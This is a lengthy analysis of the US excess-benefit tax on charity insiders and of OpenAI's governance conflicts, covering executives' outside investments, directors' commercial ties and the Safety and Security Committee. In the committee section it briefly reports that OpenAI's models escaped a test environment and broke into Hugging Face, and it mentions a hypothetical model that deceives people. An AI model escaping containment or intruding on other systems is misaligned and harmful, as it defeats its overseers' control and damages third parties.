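The court left the amounts for a later trial. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Vincent J. Fumo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), Lauber found that Fumo had received $483,890 in excess benefits over the three years. More than half of this, $254,560, was for political polls that helped him decide which candidates to endorse. Vehicles accounted for $68,894, farm equipment for $68,659 and tools for $37,162. Smaller items included phone bills, party supplies and the cost of sending the charity's garbage trucks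 62 miles to collect the rubbish from his beach properties.

Fumo said the farm equipment and personal services were "perks and gifts" he had earned by working for the charity. Under section 4958, a person's services can offset a benefit only if the charity clearly intended the benefit as pay, and the charity normally has to show that intent with records made at the time. Citizens Alliance had no such records, so the court deducted nothing for his work.

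The 25 percent tax on $483,890 was about $121,000. Fumo also owed roughly $30,000 for failing to file the form for reporting the tax. The 200 percent tax would have added about $968,000, but the IRS dropped it because he had already repaid the charity under the criminal court's order. Bloomberg Tax's *Convicted State Senator Must Pay Excise Tax on Misused Funds* (2025) put his total bill in the millions, but most of that was income tax and fraud penalties, largely for benefits he had taken from the Senate.

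In one instance, Fumo's private interest changed the charity's policy as well as its spending. The US Army Corps of Engineers planned to build up the dunes along part of the New Jersey shore. Fumo feared that higher dunes would block the ocean view from his house there and lower its value, so he had the charity spend $68,645 opposing the project. The court counted $21,695 of this as a benefit to him in the years at issue. The tax depended on what the charity had spent for his benefit, so any harm to residents who needed protection from the sea would not have affected it.

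The IRS lost on another item. In 2002 the charity paid for some of Fumo's friends to visit Cuba. Lauber agreed that it should not have paid, but found that Fumo had gained only his friends' gratitude, which did not count as an economic benefit.

### Evidence and delay

Fumo used to email his staff when he wanted the charity to buy him tools, so the emails would have been strong evidence. But in late 2003 he began to fear an FBI investigation and had his staff wipe their computers. When the FBI searched the charity's headquarters and his offices in February 2005, it recovered very few messages.

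Agents had to reconstruct the spending from other sources. One subpoenaed the shops that had sold the tools, and the charity's foreman helped identify which tools were for Fumo. Another used published rental rates to estimate what Fumo would have paid to rent the farm equipment. The IRS relied heavily on this work.

The criminal case also gave the IRS Fumo's testimony. Prosecutors can't force a defendant to testify, so his admissions were voluntary, but he probably wouldn't have made them if he had not been on trial. In March 2009 he was convicted on 137 counts, 34 of them for defrauding the charity, and he could not reargue in the Tax Court the facts that the criminal court had settled.

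The IRS waited until the criminal appeals were over before it examined Fumo's taxes, and it sent him a formal notice in May 2013. It normally has three years from the date of the charity's return to impose the section 4958 tax. That limit did not apply because the charity had filed no returns for 2003 and 2004 and Fumo had wilfully tried to evade tax for 2002.

The court ruled on his status some 17 to 19 years after the transactions, and on the amounts four years later. The criminal case, the appeals and a long series of motions took up most of that time. Deciding whether he was an insider took little of it, since the IRS asked for a ruling in February 2021 and had one by May.

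The test covered the senator even though he was outside the charity's management, but the court applied it only after he had taken the money, with evidence from searches, subpoenas and a criminal trial. Some signs of his influence had been visible much earlier. The incorporation papers gave his office as an address, and anyone who compared the charity's officers with the Senate's staff would have seen that the executive director worked for him. An AI lab could collect similar facts before it releases a model by asking who founded the lab, who brings in its money and who else employs its senior staff. But it can't subpoena an investor's emails or infer someone's influence from harm that hasn't happened yet.

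### How often the IRS investigates

Fumo's tax case began with the FBI. The IRS examines few charities on its own initiative. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it examined 889 of the main annual returns that charities and other exempt organisations file, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). Exempt organisations filed about 1.5 million information returns that year, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax. That is roughly one examination for every 1,700 returns.

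The IRS also examined 188 of the returns on which people and organisations report section 4958 tax. The same form covers several other taxes, so these figures don't show how many of the examinations concerned insiders.

The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) called the year's 33 percent rise in examinations "extraordinary". But the rise was from a very low base. The charity watchdog MinistryWatch counted 1,020 examinations in 2023 and 666 in 2024, so the 2025 figure was still below the 2023 one. The increase may not last, since TIGTA reports that the IRS division responsible for exempt organisations lost 723 employees, about 32 percent of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026.

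The IRS uses data and tips to choose the cases that look riskiest, so a low rate of examination doesn't prove that most overpayments escape notice. But an insider at a charity that attracts no complaints has little reason to expect an examination.

The IRS can lose on valuation even when everyone agrees on who the insiders are, as it did in the Fifth Circuit's *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006). *Caracci and Valuation in a Tax Status Conversion* (2007) describes the case as the first on how the IRS could impose the section 4958 tax. The Caracci family ran three nonprofit agencies that provided home nursing care in rural Mississippi. In 1995 they transferred the agencies' assets to their own new for-profit companies, which took on the agencies' debts in return. Nobody disputed that the family and the companies were disqualified persons, so the outcome depended on whether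 the assets were worth more than the debts.

The IRS said they were worth $18.5 million more and demanded over $250 million in tax from the family and the companies. It had relied on an unfinished internal estimate that ignored the debts, and it defended the figure for years before admitting the mistake at trial. The Tax Court reduced the excess to about $5.2 million and the tax to $69.7 million.

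The appeals court rejected that valuation too. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, supplied at least 95 percent of the agencies' income but paid no more than their costs and refused some claims, so the agencies' losses grew as they treated more patients. But the IRS's expert compared them with publicly traded companies, most of which were profitable. He had never valued a home nursing business before and spent two days in Mississippi, one of them trying to trace his lost luggage. The family's expert spent eight weeks there and concluded that the agencies owed more than their assets were worth. The judges held that there was no excess benefit, so the family owed nothing.

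## OpenAI's chief executive and president: outside investments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, both own shares in companies that do business with OpenAI. Like the Caracci family, they would struggle to deny that they are insiders. Altman is a voting member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which automatically makes him a disqualified person. Brockman is president of the company, and the test applies separately to the nonprofit. But he chaired the nonprofit's board until November 2023, so the five-year lookback period covers him until November 2028.

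Both men would also appear on a list of directors and officers, so for them the tax test is an improvement only if it also covers the deals that could enrich them.

### What the two men own

Their holdings became public in May 2026, when both testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. At the end of 2025, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Most of that was in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant. He also had $633 million in the financial software company Stripe, $258 million in the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences and $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras. By then he had sold his shares in the discussion site Reddit, which were worth more than $600 million on the day it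 went public in 2024.

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and had a salary of $66,000 there in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. Much of his wealth therefore depends on companies that OpenAI might buy from or invest in.

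Brockman's wealth is mostly in OpenAI itself. Newsday (2026) reported that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5 percent of a company then worth $852 billion, and that he told the court he had put none of his own money into OpenAI. He also owns shares in Helion and Cerebras, and he held the Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company.

Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a $10 million share of his family office, the firm that manages the Altman family's investments. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

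Section 4958 doesn't cover this gift. The two men aren't related, so the family rule doesn't link them, and the gift came from Altman rather than the nonprofit. But a president who owns part of the chief executive's investments has a financial reason not to question a deal that would raise their value.

### The Helion proposal

Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021 and chaired its board for years before leaving in March 2026. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the idea. In 2024, OpenAI signed a first agreement with Helion about future electricity.

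Business Today reports that he later made a much larger proposal, for OpenAI to put roughly $500 million into a $1 billion Helion funding round at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. Helion was running low on cash at the time and had fallen behind on its commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough in energy generation.

GeekWire (2026) reports that Altman's stake is worth about $1.65 billion, which is 30.6 percent of Helion at its earlier valuation of $5.4 billion. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, the existing shareholders' portion would have been worth $34 billion, and Altman's part of it about $10.4 billion. He would have gained about $8.7 billion on paper, more than 17 times what OpenAI would have invested. He could have used the gain without selling any shares. He has already pledged startup shares as security for a line of credit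 at JPMorgan, which he has used to make further investments.

Most of that $8.7 billion would have come from repricing existing shares. If OpenAI had overpaid, its own loss would have been much smaller. Helion (2026) announced that other investors put $465 million into the company in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. If, based on that valuation, Helion was worth $15 billion before the round Altman proposed and $16 billion with the new cash, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought one-seventieth of it, worth about $229 million. OpenAI would then have overpaid by about $271 million, and Altman's share of that, through his existing stake, would have been about $83 million.

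The June price is an imperfect guide to Helion's value. Thrive Capital, which led the round, is closely associated with Altman, and Helion had cited a power contract with OpenAI when it talked to possible investors.

OpenAI declined to invest, so there was no overpayment to tax. But the proposal is a useful test of whether section 4958 could have applied.

### Does the nonprofit control the company?

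Section 4958 applies to the Foundation only if it is still a public charity. A private foundation would instead face the ban on most insider deals. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why the Foundation remains a public charity, although some commentators thought the October 2025 restructuring had made it a private foundation.

But the company below the Foundation would have bought the Helion shares, not the Foundation itself. The tax covers benefits that a charity provides through an entity it controls, and under Treasury Regulation 53.4958-4, a charity controls a company if it owns more than 50 percent of the stock, by vote or by value.

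The Foundation falls well short of the threshold by value, since OpenAI's *Our structure* puts its stake at 26 percent. But it probably qualifies by vote, because its special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also restricts the creation of other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B shares. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation "controls the for-profit business", which would make it hard to deny control in a tax dispute.

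OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the regulation is about owning stock, and that a right to choose directors isn't the same as owning half the votes if other shareholders vote on other matters. If that argument succeeded, the company's deals would mostly avoid the tax, even though the nonprofit chooses its entire board. Section 4958 defines insiders by influence instead of title, but its rule for subsidiaries depends on how a company divides its shares.

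The first Helion agreement and a 2024 deal with Reddit came before the restructuring, so the IRS would have to judge control under the old ownership structure.

### Who would have received the benefit?

OpenAI's $500 million would have gone to Helion, which is itself a disqualified person if disqualified persons together own more than 35 percent of its voting power. Altman's 30.6 percent stake is 4.4 points below that threshold, assuming that his share of the votes matches his share of the value. GeekWire describes his stake as "roughly one-third," which would put him less than two points below the threshold.

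Under the definition on eCFR, the IRS would add Brockman's Helion shares to Altman's, along with any held by the Foundation's directors or by relatives of any of these people. The others would together need about $240 million of shares at the old valuation to take the total past 35 percent. A purchase by a director's sister could therefore change Helion's status, even if she had never spoken to Altman.

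Altman might owe the tax even if Helion weren't a disqualified person. Under the regulation reproduced in Missouri Southern State University's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, an excess benefit includes value that a charity provides "directly or indirectly to or for the use of any disqualified person". The IRS could argue that part of any overpayment reached Altman through his shares. On the figures above, he would then owe about $21 million on his part, compared with the roughly $68 million (25 percent of the whole overpayment) that Helion would owe if it were a disqualified person. Altman could answer that a rise in the value of his shares is too remote to count as a benefit from OpenAI.

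### A fair price ends the matter

None of this would produce any tax if OpenAI paid a fair price. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2019), the IRS must presume that the price of property is fair if a body made up entirely of people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance. That body must also have used data on comparable deals and recorded the basis for its decision. Brockman couldn't have sat on such a body for a Helion deal, since he owns Helion shares.

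Comparable deals would be hard to find for a company with no revenue and a technology that nobody has yet made commercially viable. The $35 billion valuation in Altman's proposal was more than double the one investors accepted in June 2026. In the Caracci case, the IRS failed to prove that the family's companies had given too little for the home nursing agencies, which are a far more ordinary business.

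OpenAI's power contract with Helion is even harder to price. It gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. If OpenAI gave up nothing for this right, it can't have overpaid, but Helion still benefited because it could show investors a famous customer. If Altman had kept all his Helion shares, they would be worth about $4.6 billion at the June 2026 price, nearly three times their value six months earlier.

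It's impossible to say how much of that rise came from the contract. Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from Helion starting in 2028, which is some evidence of demand from other customers, although Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Section 4958 would probably not apply in any case, because new investors, not OpenAI, paid the higher price.

### Cerebras and other interests

OpenAI has committed far more money to Cerebras for computing. Reuters puts the contract at $10 billion. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year after the restructuring, puts it at $20 billion and notes that Altman, Brockman and one director own Cerebras shares.

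Cerebras is not a 35-percent controlled entity. It was worth roughly $67 billion when it listed in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026), so OpenAI's insiders would need about $23 billion of its shares to reach that threshold. Altman's $3.2 million stake is also small. If the contract raised its value by 10 percent, he would gain $320,000, compared with a fortune that Forbes estimates at $4 billion. His Helion stake was about 500 times larger, but a rule based only on whether an executive owns shares in a supplier would treat the two deals alike.

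In the summer of 2025, Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the rocket maker Stoke Space or take a controlling stake in it. The talks are no longer active, according to people close to OpenAI. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office, so an investigator who checked only shares in Altman's own name could have missed the connection. Section 4958's family rule treats the husband as a disqualified person without any inquiry into his influence.

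Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that OpenAI has backed, falls outside the test for a different reason. Altman helped establish it and sits on its board, but he owns no shares. The 35 percent rule does not count votes cast only as a director, and a higher valuation for Merge Labs would earn him nothing. He may still want his own startup to succeed, which could affect his judgement of how much OpenAI should spend on it.

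### What recusal covered

Altman's main defence is that he recused himself. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he didn't sign it. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman left Helion's board so that the two companies could explore future partnerships.

Musk's lawyer asked Altman what recusal had meant in practice. Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out the earlier decision to consider a deal, and Altman was active at that stage. He raised Helion with the board in 2022, later proposed the $500 million investment, and asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. He also told the court that securing energy and computing takes up "a huge percentage" of his time.

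Staff who reviewed the investment doubted Helion's technology. Even though Altman was formally absent from the decision, some of them avoided the internal channel for discussing the investment because they feared their messages would become evidence in a lawsuit. The decision-makers may therefore have seen less written criticism than they needed. They still turned the investment down, which is good evidence that Altman could not simply push it through.

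Altman was more closely involved in OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit, which he helped negotiate while holding a large stake in Reddit. He told the court that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that OpenAI's board asked him to take part because he knew the background best, and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", but someone who negotiates a deal can affect its price as much as someone who votes on it.

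Recusal doesn't change a person's status under section 4958. Altman would be a disqualified person even for a deal he had never heard of. The only thing recusal can do is help show that the price was fair, by leaving the approval to people who have no stake in the other company.

OpenAI also has an audit committee that reviews conflicts involving directors and officers. The board created it after November 2023, when the previous directors briefly fired Altman. Some of them had been uneasy about how little they knew of his investments. OpenAI has not published the details of the new safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee examines a proposal when Altman first makes it or only once there are terms to approve.

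### Complaints and official inquiries

The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the IRS in 2025. Only the IRS can impose the section 4958 tax, so an outsider who wants it imposed can do no more than file a complaint. Taxpayer confidentiality prevents the IRS from telling a complainant whether it has opened an examination, so its silence is not evidence that it has cleared anyone.

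On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman asking for a briefing on the audit committee and for OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies, with a deadline of 22 May. The House committee wanted to know whether insiders could use charitable money to inflate the value of companies they partly own. That question fits the Helion proposal better than the tax does, because it covers the $8.7 billion paper gain as well as any overpayment.

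Four days later ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC, asking it to scrutinise the documents for OpenAI's planned stock market listing. They wanted conflicts of interest and executives' transactions on the public record. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they were particularly worried state pension funds would become "forced buyers" once OpenAI's shares entered pooled investment funds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also called on the SEC to make sure investors understand the conflicts.

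Disclosure would cover fairly priced deals, which section 4958 does not penalize. But disclosure works mainly by letting shareholders react, and OpenAI's public shareholders would not choose its directors. They could sell their shares, but an index-tracking pension fund can't easily do so.

The SEC declined to comment on the letter. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, cited both the letter and the House inquiry but gave no outcome for either.

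### Buying from a supplier and releasing a model

These inquiries all concern what OpenAI buys and invests in. An executive's shares can also affect a decision about when to release a model, and Brockman appears to have far more at stake in that decision than Altman, judging by Altman's disclosed investments. If a six-month delay cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, Brockman would lose about $1.5 billion on paper. Senior management accepts or rejects the safety advisers' recommendations, so a president may well influence the outcome.

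Brockman is an insider under the tax test, but the test doesn't cover such a decision. Like the hospital director with shares in the pacemaker company, he would gain from a higher share price, not from a payment by the nonprofit. The same limit applied in August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Anyone with a large stake in the company had a financial reason to want a short pause, but whatever OpenAI decided about the pause could not have been an excess benefit transaction.

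Altman's outside investments have little bearing on such decisions. If OpenAI trained fewer models, it would need less electricity and fewer chips, which might eventually hurt Helion and Cerebras. But Helion hasn't finished its first commercial plant, so delaying one model by six months would hardly affect its prospects. Altman's indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator is more relevant, because its value depends on OpenAI's value.

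Not For Private Gain credits the attorneys general with the duty of the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. This duty comes closer to addressing the problem. A director who voted for an early release to protect the share price would breach it, but the breach would be hard to prove because the same director could sincerely believe the model was safe. Another limit is that the duty applies to directors, while executives make many of these decisions before the board sees them.

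Recusal is much less practical for Brockman's interest than for purchases. Altman can stand aside whenever OpenAI deals with Helion and still do most of his job. Brockman's interest arises whenever the company decides whether to train, release or hold back a major model, and a president who stood aside from all those decisions could do little of his job.

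## OpenAI's directors and the Safety and Security Committee

If OpenAI's president can't realistically stand aside from decisions about releasing models, someone with less to gain has to be able to overrule him. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation have that job, especially those on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and four of those nine run businesses that use OpenAI's models.

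### The agreements with California and Delaware

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. California's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI has its headquarters there, and Delaware's did so because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in return for about 20 commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out nearly the same terms. Both confirm that the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and that those directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds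 of work, benefits all of humanity.

The SSC belongs to the Foundation but oversees safety across the whole group. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC must also sign a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he can attend all the PBC's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as its directors.

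The committee began with much less power. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the directors leading it, so he was helping to review his own decisions as chief executive. He had left the committee by mid-September, when it became an independent oversight body, according to a copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. But the agreements require only the committee's chair to stay off the PBC's board. When Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman among the other members, and all four now serve on both boards.

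Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove a PBC director. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to do so, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent stake meant that removing a director it supported would have required the votes of about 90 percent of the remaining shares. That would be hard to achieve, but a director who blocked several profitable releases might still worry about it.

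### What the mission-only duty rules out

The duty to consider only the mission still lets directors weigh commercial concerns. A director who believes that a six-month delay would let a less careful rival take the lead could vote for an early release on the grounds that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead. She could then count lost revenue as a threat to the mission, since OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead.

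The OpenAI Charter, which sets out the principles the PBC must use to carry out the mission, partly supports her because it lists technical leadership alongside long-term safety. But it also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead, so the mission can't simply mean winning. Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have legal force.

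The mission statement no longer contains the word "safely". A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) said this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The agreements partly address this concern, since they impose a specific duty on safety issues, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI. A director accused of neglecting safety could still argue that the mission's wording doesn't rank safety above other benefits to humanity.

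Neither agreement precisely defines a safety and security issue. A decision to release a dangerous model is obviously one, but a decision to move ten evaluators to another team might look like ordinary management. If the PBC's directors treat it that way, they may weigh shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI could make money by opposing a safety law.

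### The committee's record

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best public evidence of how the SSC works. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

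Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever executives propose. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for short delays that mattered little to them. Kolter's account also suggests that requests for data may have delayed more releases than formal decisions did. An evaluator who supplies that data slowly could also delay a release without any vote.

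The committee faced a harder decision in September 2026, over OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The committee had the final say on its release, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not specified safeguards for a Critical model in advance, so the committee presumably had to rely more on its own judgement than on a fixed standard.

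It is also unclear how much the committee hears about decisions made long before release, and its power to halt a release does little to prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

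The attorneys general may be able to find out. In October 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported that California had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware had followed by early November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

### Staff and secret terms

The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI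 that "ensures safety".

The Foundation could probably get more help if it asked. Under the California agreement, the PBC must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. But most of the people who would make that request are also responsible for the PBC's budget. Borrowed staff would have conflicts of their own, since many would own PBC shares and expect to return to jobs there, so the committee would be better off hiring some people directly.

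OpenAI has published neither the September 2024 board resolution that describes the committee's authority nor the contract that gives it a right of approval. Both would help settle what the committee can do. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If it didn't, outsiders can't tell without the resolution and the approval contract whether it had the right to.

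### Eleven disqualified persons

Under the tax test, every voting member of the Foundation's board is automatically a disqualified person. The test therefore treats a director who runs a company that depends on OpenAI's models the same as one with no commercial ties.

This does little harm in tax law, because a disqualified person owes no penalty on a fairly priced deal. A decision to release a model has no price to check, so a lab that used the tax definition would have a list of 11 names but wouldn't know which ones to worry about.

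The agreements instead look at interests as well as positions. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, which means they can't be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This standard is closer to what matters for a safety decision, but the PBC's board decides whether its own members meet it.

The number of directors who count as independent depends heavily on how strictly the board judges independence. OpenAI has described all the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. Altman is the only manager among the PBC's nine directors, so if the board looks only at employment, eight of the nine are independent. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nine as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If all those ties were disqualifying, only three directors would be independent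 (Seligman, Nakasone and Sue Desmond-Hellmann), two short of a majority.

All members of the PBC's audit, pay and nominating committees must also be independent. A generous ruling on a director's outside business could therefore put that director on the committee that reviews other people's conflicts. Stock exchanges also let boards judge their own members' independence, but they add fixed limits, such as a maximum on payments between the listed company and a director's employer. The published terms of OpenAI's agreements contain no such limit.

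### What the directors' businesses could affect

Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models and which the *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Sierra benefits when OpenAI releases a better model, but so do its competitors, so its interest in an early release is probably modest. But if OpenAI found that a widely used model was deceiving people and wanted to withdraw it the same day, Sierra might have to rebuild its products in a hurry, which would give Taylor a reason to prefer a slower repair. He also has some reason to be careful, because a misbehaving chatbot would embarrass Sierra's clients. Withdrawals are rare, so he could recuse himself from them and still do the rest of his job. Brockman couldn't do that because of his stake in OpenAI.

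D'Angelo is chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, so he has a similar interest in keeping models available. He also reportedly owns shares in Cerebras, which supplies computing to OpenAI. A short delay to one model would hardly affect Cerebras if OpenAI had to pay for the computing anyway, but a security decision could affect it more. In August 2026 OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to systems that met stricter security requirements. If the SSC ever had to decide whether Cerebras's systems were secure enough to run a dangerous model, D'Angelo would have a direct interest in the decision. The strength of that interest would depend on the size of his holding, which the *OpenAI Report Card* doesn't give.

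David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. OpenAI profiles both banks as customers on its website. Vélez and Vince might resist withdrawing a model that their staff use every day, but their banks probably depend on OpenAI less than a chatbot company does.

A model like Astra could also help criminals break into banks. Vélez and Vince might therefore want OpenAI to delay the release, or to give banks early access so that they could repair their systems first. Early access could be good policy, but a director whose bank stood to receive it would have a conflict of interest in deciding who got it. The OpenAI Foundation said that it chose Vélez and Vince for their experience of leading global institutions through technological change. Vince was also once chief risk officer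 at Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for judging the risk of rare disasters. Excluding every director with a commercial tie would deprive the board of that experience.

The tax test would also exclude any terms that Nubank or BNY agreed with OpenAI before July 2026, unless the director concerned already had substantial influence at the time. This is because the lookback period doesn't cover people who become insiders after a deal. But a favourable contract could still affect a director's judgement for as long as it lasts.

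Adebayo Ogunlesi's interest is more distant. His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. One delayed model would have little effect on the fund, but a long pause in training across the industry could reduce demand for its data centres. Kolter is tied to a company that tests AI models, which raises a separate question about outside evaluators.

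None of these reported interests depends on OpenAI's value as directly as Brockman's does, but the Foundation's stake does. Every director is responsible for that stake, so adding directors from outside the PBC wouldn't remove the board's financial interest in OpenAI's value. Not For Private Gain estimates that the stake was worth about $190 billion after OpenAI's 2026 fundraising, so a delay that cut the company's value by 5 percent would cost the Foundation $9.5 billion on paper.

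Bracy (2026) observes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. A gradual sale would reduce the financial conflict without reducing the Foundation's influence, and would give it cash for grants. But the Foundation would give up any later rise in the shares' value, which it could have spent on its mission.

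### Paul Christiano's appointment

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

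Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for someone joining OpenAI. According to Сизов, he sees a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably.

Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict, but the government loses his help in testing other companies' models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. Whether his recusal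 fully answers this criticism depends on how much he still advises on standards that would apply to every lab.

The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum". Under California's wording, one "current" nonprofit director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that an existing director would leave the PBC's board. OpenAI added a new person instead, so nine directors still served on both boards. Delaware's wording clearly allows this, since it requires only that two directors be outside the PBC's board.

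### Whether two separate directors are enough

OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap could have practical benefits. Directors who see the PBC's budgets and hiring plans may notice early that a team is too small to test the next model. If OpenAI had to withdraw a model overnight, a single group could decide in one call, whereas two separate boards might give the executives conflicting instructions. And because the PBC's directors are allowed to consider only the mission on safety issues, someone on both boards should, in theory, reach the same answer in either role.

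The observer seats weaken the argument that sharing directors is needed for information, since Kolter and Christiano can attend the PBC's board meetings without being PBC directors. Speed doesn't require shared directors either, because the SSC can halt a release on its own. The shared duty is a better argument, but it applies only once the directors have accepted that a question is about safety. On everything else, PBC directors balance the mission against profit, and they may find it hard to switch ways of thinking from one agenda item to the next. The agreements require annual training on these separate loyalties, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

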